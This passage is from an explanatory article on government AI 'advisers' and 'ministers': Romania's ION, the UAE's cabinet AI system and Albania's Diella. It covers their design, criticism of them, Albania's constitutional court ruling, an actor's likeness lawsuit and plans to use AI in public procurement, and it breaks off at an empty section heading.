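# AI systems as government advisers and ministers: Romania's ION and Albania's Diella

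## AI systems named as advisers: Romania and the United Arab Emirates

Two European governments have given software an official title. In March 2023 Romania's prime minister, Nicolae Ciucă, introduced ION, a system for collecting citizens' opinions, as his honorary adviser. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, which began as an assistant on the government's online services portal, as a minister for public procurement, the state's buying of goods, works and services. This buying is usually done through tenders, in which firms bid for a public contract under published criteria. Each system has an avatar, a face and voice through which the public interacts with it. Kayser-Bril notes in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, an article for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, that Diella's avatar is run by a large language model, a program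 trained on large amounts of text that writes replies to questions and requests. ION's makers described a simpler program that sorts messages written by people.

Advisers and ministers have very different legal roles. A minister votes in cabinet, signs acts that bind firms and citizens, and answers to parliament. An adviser only provides advice, which the prime minister can follow, ignore or never read. The advice has no effect until someone with authority acts on it, and that person remains responsible. A government can therefore call a program an adviser without changing who is responsible. The practical questions matter more for an adviser, namely whether its information is good and whether anyone in government uses it.

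### The launch of ION

Ciucă opened the cabinet meeting of 1 March 2023 with what he called a surprise. *PM Ciuca publicly introduces ION, the first honorary government advisor* (Mirea, 2023) reports that he told ministers ION would carry Romanians' proposals, problems and wishes to the government in real time. A full-length mirror with blue text scrolling across it stood beside him. ION greeted him in a deep, calm voice, said its role was to represent Romanians "like in a mirror", and asked what it should know about Romania. Its name is *noi*, Romanian for "we", spelled backwards, and is also the Romanian form of John.

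On Facebook, Ciucă claimed a world first. He also promised, bne IntelliNews reported, that the government would be able to consult public opinion at any time on the matters before it.

ION's main developer was Humans.ai, a Bucharest AI and blockchain company, working with volunteer Romanian researchers. Nicu Sebe, a computer scientist at the University of Trento and head of AI at Humans.ai, coordinated the research. The Ministry of Research, Innovation and Digitalization ran the website, ion.gov.ro. LBB's *How Did an AI Get an Official Job in the Romanian Government?* (2023), published on an advertising trade site, credits the advertising agency McCann Romania with developing ION alongside Humans.ai, and values the press coverage of ION's first appearance at more than 3 million euros.

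### From comments to a summary

Romanians could reach ION by typing into a box on the website or by tagging a post on Facebook, Instagram or Twitter with @noisuntemion ("we are ION"). The team also planned to take the mirror to public events to gather comments. The website had a video and a chat box but did not interact with users, according to Romania Insider's *Romanian government to include ION, the first AI honorary advisor* (2023).

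The team set out what should happen next in a question-and-answer sheet, *Ce este ION?* (2023) ("What is ION?"), and *Deep (Learning) State*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, fills in the technical detail:

1. Software filters the incoming posts for relevance to national or international affairs.
2. A language-processing model extracts the topic of each post, such as healthcare or energy, along with any people, places or events it mentions. A second model scores the post as positive or negative, and how strongly.
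3. A clustering algorithm puts messages with similar meaning together, so that a hundred differently worded complaints about hospital queues become one group with a short description.
4. Another algorithm links related groups. Complaints about hospitals and praise for them end up in the same larger cluster. The team called the resulting map an "opinion graph".
5. The system follows the graph over time, and officials look for significant changes.

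According to *Romania Introduces AI Government Adviser Ion* (2023), the government receives a digest of topics with a measure of how widespread each one is. Humans.ai's own account, *Meet ION, Romania's first AI government counselor*, adds that the software picks out the most influential posts by counting likes and comments. The company also called the grouping neutral because humans do not supervise the algorithms. But "unsupervised" learning means that nobody labels examples for the software beforehand, which has no bearing on whether the people who write in resemble those who don't.

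An invented town of 1,000 adults shows how much that can matter. The hospital is the main worry for 600 of them, and parking is for the other 400. One in twenty of the hospital group writes to the system once, which makes 30 messages. The parking group is angrier, and one in ten of them writes three times, which makes 120. Then a single organiser with ten accounts posts 15 messages from each against a planned refugee shelter, adding 150.

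| Topic | Residents who put it first | Share of messages before the campaign | Share of messages after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| Parking | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| Shelter | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Even though the clustering put every message in the right group, the mayor comes away believing that the town's chief worry is one that no resident put first. Ranking by likes makes this worse, because if the ten accounts like one another's posts, each post starts with nine likes. Counting each account once would reduce the campaign to 10 of 80 accounts, but parking would still lead the hospital by 40 to 30, because drivers were more willing to write in. To correct for that, an analyst has to know something about who is writing, as a pollster does.

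### The case for ION and the case against

The team behind ION argued that the pandemic had proved governments need relevant information quickly, and that social media comments were ready evidence of how citizens rate public services. Sebastian Burduja, the minister responsible, saw ION as a way to strengthen democracy and, in remarks quoted by CoinGeek, called it a first experiment in connecting ordinary citizens to decision-makers. *Deep (Learning) State* welcomed the idea on similar grounds, arguing that politicians already guess at the public's wishes from polls, press reports and lobbyists, and that companies have long read social media to see what customers think.

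Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties argued that the government was treating social media as the public space although not everyone uses it, and that regular posters would get a louder voice (Khatsenkova, 2023, *Romania's prime minister has hired the world's first AI government adviser*). He wanted ION kept out of making new policy, but thought it might be useful for collecting feedback on existing policies. Khatsenkova also describes a precedent for an organiser using ten accounts to distort the sample. In Poland a few months earlier, fake accounts had pushed anti-Ukrainian hashtags until opposition to refugees looked massive.

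Outside experts disagreed about how easy such manipulation would be. In Vice's *AI Adviser 'Hired' by the Romanian Government To Read People's Minds*, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward thought outsiders would find it hard to trick the system, though he warned that social media amplifies unhappy people and that the models need adjusting for this. Nigel Cannings, who founded a speech-software company, expected bad actors to flood the system. Cannings seems to be right, at least about ION as its makers described it, because anybody could add a tag to a post and the published design includes no step for checking that a hundred messages come from a hundred people.

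Sebe answered that ION gauged public opinion and offered suggestions, which the prime minister need not follow. The researchers also promised to watch the model closely and change it if things went wrong. Humans.ai later made a bolder claim in MIT Solve's *ION*, the company's application to a Massachusetts Institute of Technology programme that backs social ventures. It argued that placing the mirror in schools, parks and subway stations would bring in people who are not online and make the data representative. This would bring in some of those people, but passers-by who stop to talk to a mirror are also self-selected, and combining two self-selected groups doesn't produce a cross-section of the country.

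On 1 March 2023 the research ministry stated in the site's privacy policy, *Politica de confidentialitate* (2023), that it would process the social media usernames of people who posted messages for ION. Two days later it stated in the terms of use, *Termeni si Conditii* (2023), that tagged posts involved no personal data, and gave usernames as an example of what it did not use. The statements contradict each other. The promise of anonymity fails if the software keeps usernames, but without them it cannot tell whether 150 messages came from 150 citizens or from ten accounts posting 15 times each.

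At the end of ION's first month, the ministry's own press release listed data protection among the main issues people had raised, along with the relationship between ministry representatives and the company behind the project (Mirea 2023, *AI gov't adviser ION receives 750k messages, over 2.5 million visits*). 3 Seas Europe's *How Romania Unveiled the World's First AI Governmental Assistant* mentions an investigation by the data protection agency into compliance with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The outcome does not appear to be public.

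Within two weeks of the launch, Sebe acknowledged that ION had not been answering the prime minister at the event. Romania Insider's *Romania's AI government advisor ION received half a million messages since release* (2023) reported that someone had played recorded replies. Sebe said that was how things stood at the time, and that the system could certainly respond in real time as well. It may have done so later, since 3 Seas Europe's account mentions a reboot in the middle of a question session with high-school students, which suggests that a program was running. The volunteers also wrote in ION's name when they chose to. RFE/RL's *Romania's AI Political Adviser Is Already In Hot Water* quotes a first-person apology, "I, Ion, do not (yet) make videos," which appeared after the town hall of Ciugud complained that a promotional video used an image of a local school without permission.

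Because of the recording, the one demonstration with a national audience gave no evidence that ION's message sorting worked. The recording doesn't show that the sorting failed either, since the talking mirror is incidental to that job.

### What became of ION

The ministry counted more than half a million messages in the first ten days, and 750,000 messages and over 2.5 million website visits in the first month. Around the same time, 3 Seas Europe put the total at 800,000 messages, from which the software had extracted 5,000 linked topics. These figures measure input, and the closest thing to a published result is a list of concerns that Romania Insider relayed in mid-March: education, healthcare and conditions for people with disabilities, low salaries and pensions, more parks and bike lanes, traffic in Bucharest, Brașov and Ploiești, and corruption. Most ministers could have named these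 concerns without the software, and the list did not rank them or show how common each was.

Ciucă left office in June 2023, three months after the launch. About a year into the project, Humans.ai applied to MIT Solve and described ION as still at the pilot stage. The company claimed more than 5 million interactions with citizens and continuous use by two successive governments, but gave no example of a report or of a decision that followed from one. On its current website, *The Blockchain of AIs*, it credits ION with briefings that "shaped national policy decisions", again without naming any. An illustration on the same page shows ION connected to 47 ministries, although Ciucă's cabinet had 21 ministers.

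No ION report that a minister received or used appears to be public, in English or Romanian. Such reports may exist, since advice to a prime minister often stays private. But the evidence that ION informed the government comes from its developer, in one text written to seek backing and another written to attract customers.

Records conflict about ION's later status. Kayser-Bril reports that the official website stopped responding in early 2025. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, lists the project as "Active" in its database of AI policies, in an entry titled *ION* (2025) that a national contact point added on 25 September 2025. *Project Ion* (2025), an entry in the Civic Tech Field Guide, which volunteers and researchers maintain to track civic technology, lists it as "stagnant or on pause" and has a banner saying it has been put to rest. That entry was last changed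 in July 2026. The website's failure deserves more weight than the OECD label because the site was the main way citizens were supposed to speak to ION. ION had most likely stopped working as a public service by early 2025. It is unclear whether anyone ever withdrew its title.

### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has also named an AI system as an adviser, but its software analyses the government's papers instead of the public's posts. On 20 June 2025 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025) quotes his post on X. The system would also join the Ministerial Development Council, which reviews policy before it reaches the cabinet, and the boards of all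 federal bodies and government companies. He said it would support decisions, analyse them immediately and give technical advice, but did not mention a vote.

The appointment seems to have gone ahead. An undated official page, Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System*, describes the system in the present tense as an advisory member of "all federal, ministerial, and government company boards", though it does not mention the cabinet. *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government*, in the newsletter Middle East AI News, also dates the system's place on federal boards to January 2026. Neither source gives an example of the system's advice.

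The UAE has since announced wider plans for AI in government. In April 2026 the prime minister added artificial intelligence to the name of the Ministerial Development Council. This was part of a programme to move half of government sectors, services and operations to "agentic" AI (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy) within two years, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*. In November the cabinet took up a platform for government services called FedAI, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026).

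The UAE cabinet approved a "Cabinet AI Advisor" on 2 September 2026. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* describes 32 specialised AI advisers that analyse the policies and laws put before the cabinet. They estimate the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each item, compare it with practice abroad, and make recommendations from an approved set of sources. They also follow up on how ministries carry out decisions. The government has not said whether this is the National Artificial Intelligence System under a new name or a second system.

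The weak point in a system like this is whoever approves its sources, though ten hostile accounts could not flood it. Outsiders have little chance of checking its output, because the government promises to keep cabinet matters confidential. At the same meeting, the ministers approved a system for issuing cabinet decisions "within a governed framework", with support from agentic AI and the new adviser. This goes beyond advice as ION's makers conceived it. The stated aims are continuity and speed, but the government has not said which steps the software performs and which remain with ministers.

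## Albania's appointment of Diella and the constitutional objections

Albania's government went further than Romania's or the UAE's by calling its software, Diella, a minister. President Bajram Begaj's decrees made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for setting up and running a virtual minister, but Begaj never appointed Diella to any post. The legal dispute is about the difference between Rama's duty and Diella's title.

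### The announcement and the decrees

Rama presented his new cabinet to an assembly of his Socialist Party on 11 September 2025, four months after it won a fourth term. Diella would oversee all public procurement, according to bne IntelliNews' *Albania names world's first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* (2025). In a Facebook post quoted in CP24's *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption* (2025), Rama described Diella as a cabinet member "not present physically" and promised tenders free of corruption.

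The president then issued two decrees, and news reports disagree about which one dealt with Diella. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) places the key clause, Article 2, in the decree of 15 September. A Constitutional Court announcement, reprinted by the Kosovo newspaper Epoka e Re in *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026), places it in decree 331 of 12 September, which appointed Rama as prime minister. Decree 333 of 15 September appointed the rest of the cabinet.

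The confusion probably arose because both decrees cover Diella. Opposition lawmakers later challenged a sentence in the second decree as well, and the Albanian Government's list of the cabinet suggests what it was. In that list, Rama's own entry gives him responsibility for "the establishment and functioning" of the virtual Ministry of Artificial Intelligence Diella. (English versions of the clause vary between "minister" and "ministry".)

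Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government* notes that Diella is not among the 16 ministers Begaj named. When Adea Pirdeni became a minister of state through an ordinary appointment in January 2024, Begaj signed a decree that named her, gave her title and cited Articles 93 and 98 of the constitution (ABC News Albania's *Minister for public administration and anticorruption decreed* (2024)). He has signed no such decree for Diella.

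Reporters asked the Presidency for the legal basis. According to Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the 'Virtual Minister' Be Carried Out?*, the Presidency replied that Article 2 gave the prime minister "a specific function" proposed by the Socialist Party, and that Rama met the conditions in Articles 102 and 103 of the constitution. The reply addressed Rama's qualifications but not Diella's. CP24 reported that when journalists asked Begaj whether the arrangement violated the constitution, he stopped short of calling Diella's role a ministerial post.

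The government has been less careful, and its website gives Diella the title "Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence". Rama used the same title in parliament and spoke of Diella as a member of the new cabinet.

### The session of 18 September

Parliament met on 18 September to debate and vote on the government's programme. Rama told lawmakers that he would not read the programme out and would spend most of his address on innovation and artificial intelligence, according to the government's published text. He also warned the opposition that if they banged on tables, the session would last no longer than a vote.

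Rama then asked parliament to give Diella the floor. He explained that the president's decree placed Diella under his responsibility, so it could address the chamber only during his speaking time. Earlier in the speech he had said that the ministers would present their own areas one by one, so by his account Diella lacked a minister's ordinary opportunity to speak.

*Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) describes a three-minute video, shown on two large screens, of the avatar in traditional Albanian dress. In a scripted answer to the legal objection, the avatar said that the constitution refers to institutions that serve the people, not to "chromosomes, of flesh or blood". It said that what counts is duties, accountability and transparency, and that Diella embodied these values as strictly as any human colleague. It conceded that Diella has no citizenship,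 but added that it has no personal ambition or interests. The avatar also complained that being called unconstitutional had hurt, and Koha put this complaint in the headline of *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*.

Opposition lawmakers banged on their tables, and DW reported that some walked out. The speaker cut the debate short, and the session ended after 25 minutes. The opposition boycotted the vote, and the programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament, where the Socialists hold 83 seats. The Democratic Party, the main opposition party, asked for the session to be repeated because the Socialists had cancelled the debate.

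Gazmend Bardhi, who leads the Democratic Party's lawmakers, had already dismissed the idea on Facebook after the announcement, writing, "Prime minister's buffoonery cannot be turned into legal acts of the Albanian state." Opposition lawmakers also alleged that the government would use Diella to hide corruption, but Semini notes that they did not explain how.

Artan Fuga, a professor of communications and member of Albania's Academy of Sciences, told DW that Rama had used AI to create "a second center of attention". The opposition disputed the result of the May election and could have spent the session on that or on the programme, but it argued about the avatar instead.

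Rama replied that people had seriously misunderstood Diella's role. He presented Diella as part of a larger plan to spread AI through the administration. A new body called AI 4 would help by recruiting Albanian and foreign experts and building companies in which the state holds shares. The avatar's script described Diella's purpose more modestly, as helping people rather than replacing them.

Fuga's description fits what happened on 18 September, whatever Rama intended. Rama chose the subject and showed the video before turning to the rest of his programme, which then passed without a proper debate. The opposition contributed to that result. It had heard Rama's warning about the tables and could have let the three-minute video play, then talked about the election. As for Bardhi's charge, a theatrical launch doesn't show that there is no working software behind it.

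### The argument that Diella cannot be a minister

The constitutional objection has several steps:

1. The constitution limits who may be a minister. Article 103 opens the post to anyone eligible for parliament, and only adult Albanian citizens are eligible.
2. A minister takes office through a formal appointment. The president appoints each minister on the prime minister's proposal, under Article 98.
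3. The work of a minister requires a person. Ministers deliberate and vote in cabinet, and they bear responsibility for what they decide.
4. Diella is not a citizen or a person, and no decree appoints it.
5. Diella therefore cannot be a minister, and a decree that made it one would breach the constitution.

The third step needs the most defence, because software can easily produce a "yes" or "no" when a cabinet votes. DW reads Article 100, which governs how the cabinet takes decisions, as requiring every member to be a natural person (a human being, in legal terms) who can deliberate, vote and carry moral and political responsibility. This is a reasonable inference from what the cabinet does. A person who votes in cabinet can be made to explain the vote, lose office over it or stand trial for it. Diella has no career to lose, and if its advice turned out to be corrupt, any penalty that mattered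 would fall on the people who built, ran or relied on it.

Sokol Hazizaj, an Albanian legal expert, told DW that the constitutional meaning of "minister" is "inseparable from a physical person" and from the responsibilities of the role, because a minister answers to citizens, which an algorithm cannot do. He added that Albania's laws on data protection and the civil service do not settle how AI may operate in government or who is legally accountable for what it does.

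In its speech, the avatar replied that the constitution is about duties, not biology. That argument might have some force if the constitution only listed duties, but it also makes citizenship a condition of eligibility for parliament, and Diella is not a citizen, as the avatar admitted in the speech. Changing that rule would take a constitutional amendment, and the Socialists are ten seats short of the 93 needed to pass one alone.

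### The reply that nobody appointed a minister

A better reply is to accept nearly all of this, including that Diella cannot be a minister, but to note that Begaj never made it one. He appointed a prime minister and 16 ministers, all of them people, and gave the prime minister an extra task. Giving Diella the title of minister as an honor does not break the rules on who can be a minister, as long as nobody treats its output as a minister's official act.

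This reply succeeds against the five-step argument, since the decrees did not do what the conclusion forbids. But anyone who relies on it has to concede that "Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence" is a label with no legal powers, and that Diella was never a member of the cabinet in the sense that Pirdeni is. The government therefore cannot defend the decrees this way and also claim to have appointed the world's first AI minister.

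The reply also does not answer a second objection, which applies whatever Diella is. The president's power to appoint a prime minister does not obviously include a power to give him new duties. Bardhi's colleagues later argued that President Begaj had done this without any basis in the constitution or in law.

### The Cakaj precedent

Rama had once before held formal responsibility for a post while someone else did the work. In late 2018 he proposed Gent Cakaj as foreign minister, but then-President Ilir Meta refused, saying Cakaj did not meet the legal criteria. In January 2019 Rama nominated himself instead. Meta appointed him, and Rama then delegated the minister's powers to Cakaj, according to Vox News' *The Constitutional Court and the case of Gent Cakaj* (2025). Periskopi's *Edi Rama sí leaves other solution* described this as a temporary solution until a new Constitutional Court could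 settle the dispute.

In both cases Rama was legally responsible for a role that the public associated with someone or something else. But in 2019 he legally became the minister of an existing foreign ministry with established powers. Cakaj was also a person, who could exercise the powers Rama delegated to him and answer questions about how he used them. In 2025 Rama did not take over an existing ministry, and he had no rejected candidate to work around. The 2019 precedent therefore supports a prime minister holding a second responsibility himself, but not delegating a minister's powers to software.

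### The Constitutional Court's ruling

Sali Berisha, the former president and prime minister who heads the Democratic Party, told its lawmakers that they must urgently take Begaj's decree to the Constitutional Court (Periskopi's *Berisha sends "Dielle" to Constitutional*). Thirty-nine of the party's lawmakers, more than the required fifth of parliament, then asked the Court to annul Article 2 of the first decree and the sentence in the second. They argued that Begaj had created a new ministerial structure and given Rama a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or the law, and that this bypassed the safeguards for appointing a minister.

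The Court took up the case on 26 May 2026, working from documents, and rejected it by a majority on 8 October. In the announcement that Epoka e Re reprinted, it considered three routes by which it might review the decrees and closed each one:

- It can review normative acts, meaning acts that lay down general rules. The clause about Diella affected only the prime minister and created no new powers or structures, so it was not normative.
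- It can settle disputes over powers between state institutions. The 39 lawmakers were not a party to any such dispute and had suffered no direct harm from one, so they had no standing to raise it.
- It can decide whether the holder of a constitutional office was eligible for it. Whatever words the decrees used, Diella did not hold one.

The Court's reasoned decision followed on 9 November 2026. Passages quoted in Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) describe the virtual minister as an AI program that is not a natural person, cannot act independently in law and has no rights of its own. The rules on ministers' eligibility therefore do not apply to it. The Court added that Diella is not a ministry either, because it has no organisational structure, assets of its own or independent legal responsibility. The Court treated it as a tool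 for processing data in public procurement.

The critics and the Court agreed that Diella is not a person. The critics argued that it therefore fails the test for ministers, but the Court found that there was no candidate to test. The decrees stood because the Court rejected the claim in the avatar's speech that Diella could hold its place in government on the same footing as a human colleague.

According to 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën"* (2026), the Court also held that the prime minister had the power to create the platform. This partly answers the objection about new duties. Zëri reports that two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have annulled the clauses as unconstitutional.

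The ruling leaves the decrees in force, but it does not permit an AI minister. The Court stressed that using AI cannot change who holds public powers or who answers for their use, and that a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace those powers. That seems to rule out a repeat of the Cakaj arrangement, with Rama delegating a minister's powers to Diella. It also gives a losing bidder an argument if officials let the software alone choose the winner of a tender. The bidder could ask which official had the legal power to award the contract and whether that official made the decision, without having to settle whether Diella is a minister.

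## What Diella does, from chatbot to public tenders

Diella's only established job is helping people find services and obtain documents on e-Albania, the government's online portal for public services. The Constitutional Court treated it as a tool for processing data in public procurement, but that role is still a plan, which the government has revised several times since September 2025. No account of an Albanian tender that used Diella appears to be public.

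### The parts of the system

Diella is several pieces of software under one name and face. AKSHI, Albania's National Agency for Information Society, runs e-Albania and built Diella with Microsoft, which supplies OpenAI's language models through its cloud service, Azure. According to Pillay's TIME article *The World's First AI-Powered Minister Tests the Future of Government* (2025), AKSHI fine-tuned a version of OpenAI's GPT model. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of the work it will do. AKSHI also wrote the scripts that steer Diella's replies. The documents come from e-Albania's systems, and the avatar has the face and voice of the actor Anila Bisha.

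Suppose a father needs a family certificate for his son's school but doesn't know what the document is called. AKSHI has not published a full design, but the process would probably go roughly like this. He types or speaks his question, and the language model works out which service he wants. AKSHI's scripts steer the reply towards that service so that the model doesn't make up a procedure. e-Albania then takes the family's details from the state's records, generates the certificate and adds a digital seal, which lets the school check that the document is genuine and unaltered. The avatar delivers the reply, and the father downloads the file.

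If the language model misinterprets the father's request, he may end up at the wrong service, but the names and dates on any certificate he gets still come from the state's records. Tenders lack this protection because the model's own text would become the draft that officials work from.

DW reported that the government had given no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision. Erjon Curraj, a specialist in digital transformation quoted in Arab News' *Experts question Albania's AI-generated minister*, said that Diella depends entirely on the quality of its data and the reliability of the models behind it. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) describes Diella as technically still a chatbot and reports that in February 2026 the IT expert Besmir Semanaj saw no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker.

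### What the usage figures measure

The Albanian Government counted 972,000 interactions with Diella between its launch on 19 January 2025 and September of that year, or about 4,000 a day. It also counted 36,000 documents with Diella's digital seal. No newer official count appears to be public.

The number of interactions doesn't show how many people Diella helped, since someone who asks the same question five times because the answers are useless could add five to the total. The number of documents is a more reliable measure, because a citizen could use each one. But e-Albania offered most public services online before Diella existed, and many of the people who got documents would probably have found the right page without it. There were 27 interactions for every sealed document, which may mean that most people only wanted information, or that many gave up.

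E-Albania's systems produced the documents, so the government's wording, that they carried its seal, is more accurate than Pillay's, that Diella "issued" them. Neither figure relates to procurement.

### The actor's lawsuit

Anila Bisha was at home watching the presentation of the new cabinet on 11 September 2025 when she saw that Diella, the AI minister, had her face and voice. In February 2026 she went to the Administrative Court. Shehu reports that, according to Bisha's filing, Bisha signed a contract in December 2024 that allowed the use of her image and voice for the e-Albania assistant for one year. She says nobody told her about the ministerial role.

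Bisha is seeking €1 million in moral damages, which compensate for non-financial harm. The defendants are the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, Rama and the private company that helped produce the avatar. She also asked the court to suspend the use of her likeness until it rules. A government representative said the claim "has no basis" and that the court would decide who is right.

Elton Peppo, who teaches law at the University of Tirana, told Shehu that using a person's image or voice beyond the agreed purpose or period breaches data protection law. By Bisha's account of the contract, Diella's debut as a minister fell within the agreed year, so Bisha's objection to that use depends on whether it went beyond the agreed purpose. For uses after December 2025, she can also argue that her permission had expired.

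Bisha told Shehu she had worried about what the avatar would say in parliament. An actor who lends her face to a help desk has good reason to object when the government uses it to argue its case there, even though the government could answer that the minister is the same assistant with a new title. That answer would fit the Constitutional Court's later description of Diella as a tool.

The court scheduled a hearing on the suspension for 23 February 2026. As of early December, no ruling on the suspension or the damages appears to be public.

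### The 83 assistants

In October 2025, Rama announced at a conference in Berlin that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 "children", meaning AI assistants for each Socialist member of parliament. According to *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025), a briefing by the Canadian law firm McCarthy Tétrault, the assistants would record parliamentary sessions, brief members on what they had missed, suggest responses during debates and help with European Union legislation.

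Nesta, a British innovation foundation, describes them a little differently, as administrative tools that monitor lawmakers' attendance and track their commitments. The difference matters to lawmakers because a summary of a missed session helps them, while a record of their absences is more useful to their party leader.

The government expected the assistants to be working by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, there is no public sign that any of them exists.

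### From awarding tenders to advising on them

The first and broadest claim about Diella's role in procurement came in September 2025, when Semafor's *Albania appoints first AI minister to oversee public procurement* reported that the bot "will award all public tenders".

Within a month the plan had become much more limited. Pillay reported on 10 October that Diella was not yet in use in procurement, and that AKSHI intended to use it at four stages of a tender. A human procurement expert would have to approve its recommendation at each stage.

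Rama also began to stress how little power the software had. "Diella does not make decisions — we decide for her!" he said at the presentation of Startup Albania, a platform for startup grants. Euronews Albania's *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella* reports the remark but does not date it. Rama described the software's job as processing data and giving quick answers.

Rama said that the Startup Albania platform would use AI to process grant applications and that applicants would be able to see their status at any moment. "Processing" could mean checking that applications are complete, which is clerical work, or ranking them, which comes close to deciding who gets the money, even if an official signs the list afterwards.

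### A tender, step by step

An invented tender for 20 ambulances shows where the software would be used. The first four steps follow the plan Pillay described. The later ones draw on Rama's speech of November 2026 and on the 2024 amendments to Albania's procurement law. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026), a policy paper for the civil society group European Movement Albania, summarises those amendments.

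1. **Terms of reference.** The health ministry describes what it needs, including the equipment in each ambulance and the delivery date. Diella would write a draft, and a procurement expert would correct and approve it.
2. **Eligibility criteria.** These are the conditions a firm must meet to bid. Diella would propose them and the expert would sign off. If the draft demands that a bidder has sold 50 ambulances in three years, and only two dealers have, the contest is down to two firms before it starts.
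3. **Price ceiling.** This is the most the state will pay, and officials set it before bids come in. If ministries have recently paid around €65,000 per ambulance, the software might propose €1.3 million for 20. The expert would again sign off. A ceiling below the market price can leave the ministry with no bids, while a generous one gives bidders room to charge more.
4. **Document checks.** Each firm has to prove, for example, that it has paid its taxes. Diella would check that the documents are valid, and the expert would approve the result, which can knock a bidder out.
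5. **Evaluation.** Officials compare the remaining bids against the published criteria. This was not one of the four stages in 2025, but in November 2026 Rama said that Diella would supervise it, with people still making the decisions. The amended law also allows AI to support electronic auctions. A procurement expert whom Brojka interviewed had more modest uses in mind, such as guiding questions for evaluators and numerical scores in place of words like "sufficient".
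6. **Award.** An official chooses the winner. The government no longer claims that Diella will do this.
7. **Appeal.** A losing firm can complain, which may freeze the tender. The law foresees AI in the digital complaints system, where it would automate the freezing and unfreezing according to the response to the complaint. Brojka's summary mentions no human sign-off here, although a mistaken release could let the ministry go ahead before anyone had dealt with the complaint properly.
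8. **Contract monitoring.** The ministry checks that the ambulances arrive on time and with the right equipment. The law allows AI to help. Brojka's interviewee thought it would be useful for tracking deadlines and statistics, but wanted people to judge the quality of what the state receives.

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Pillay that government AI tools should get more scrutiny the larger their effects are and the more they make decisions themselves instead of assisting. Diella only assists in the four-stage plan, but its effects could still be large because the first three stages determine who can compete and for how much money.

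The expert needs to see the purchases behind the €1.3 million figure before signing to check whether those ambulances were comparable. Otherwise, they have to take the figure on trust. Enio Kaso, AKSHI's director of AI, told Pillay that everything is "technically logged and monitored" and that the aim is to make the system as explainable as possible. AKSHI had not clarified how citizens could review those explanations. Georg Neumann of the Open Contracting Partnership, which works with governments on procurement, said there had been "very little transparency" about what the AI presents.

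The software in these steps may not be Diella. In May 2026, Brojka believed that AKSHI would buy a different AI system for procurement, though the agency had not answered questions about it. Rama has since used Diella's name for the whole project. Both accounts could be true if the new software is given Diella's name and face, but then the e-Albania chatbot's record would be weak evidence of how well the procurement system will work.

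### The model of November 2026

On 17 November 2026 the government presented a new model of centralised purchasing. Diella introduced it in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. Rama's speech, published by the government's Media and Information Agency in *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, contains the fullest official account so far of what the software will do.

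The model is built around the Central Purchasing Operator, the state body that runs joint purchases for ministries. Rama said the new system was part of the coming year's budget discussion for the first time, so that ministries could plan their purchases and make them on time. Kokonozi (2026) adds in *Rama*, a report for the public broadcaster RTSH, that procurement will have its own administration and that the government is encouraging municipalities to centralise their purchasing too. Centralisation should make AI easier to introduce, since fewer offices would have to learn to use it, but one badly designed template could affect purchases across the government.

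The main change for businesses would be a virtual file. Firms now need time and staff to collect paperwork for each bid. Under the new system, Rama said, their information would pass through Diella from a file that opens with a single click and is linked to more than 40 public registers.

This is probably the easiest part of the plan to achieve, and it hardly needs a language model. Checking whether a firm has paid its taxes is a database query, much like producing a family certificate on e-Albania. The hard cases will be firms with incorrect entries, which need a quick way to correct them before a deadline, and foreign firms, whose records are mostly in other countries' registers.

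Rama's plans for the tender itself are more ambitious. He said technical specifications, price ceilings, and the examination and evaluation of bids would be "under Diella's supervision", and that Diella was being prepared to offer solutions for every step of the process. In the 2025 plan, the software made proposals and a person checked them. "Supervision" suggests the reverse, with officials doing the work and the software checking it. An official who overrules the software's warning may have to justify that later, whereas changing its draft is only editing. The government has not explained which arrangement it means.

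Rama then announced a second avatar, Gjoni, which would "appear soon" and handle a series of procurement processes, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni*. He hoped people would believe that winning bidders deserved to win once Diella and Gjoni had much more control of the process. He promised that losing bidders could go through a tender's records by hand, page by page, and that humans would still make the decisions. He did not explain how Gjoni's work would differ from Diella's.

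The promise about records may be more useful to bidders than a second avatar. A firm that can see how officials arrived at a price ceiling or a score has something specific to challenge, whether a person or a program produced the number.

Rama also defended the existing system. By his figures, procedures without competition fell from 31% of the total in 2012 to 2.4% last year, and 23% of Albanian contracts in 2025 attracted only one bid, against 32.3% in the European Union. Diella cannot have caused these figures, since Rama said in the same speech that the government was only now ready to start building the new electronic system.

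### When procurement might start

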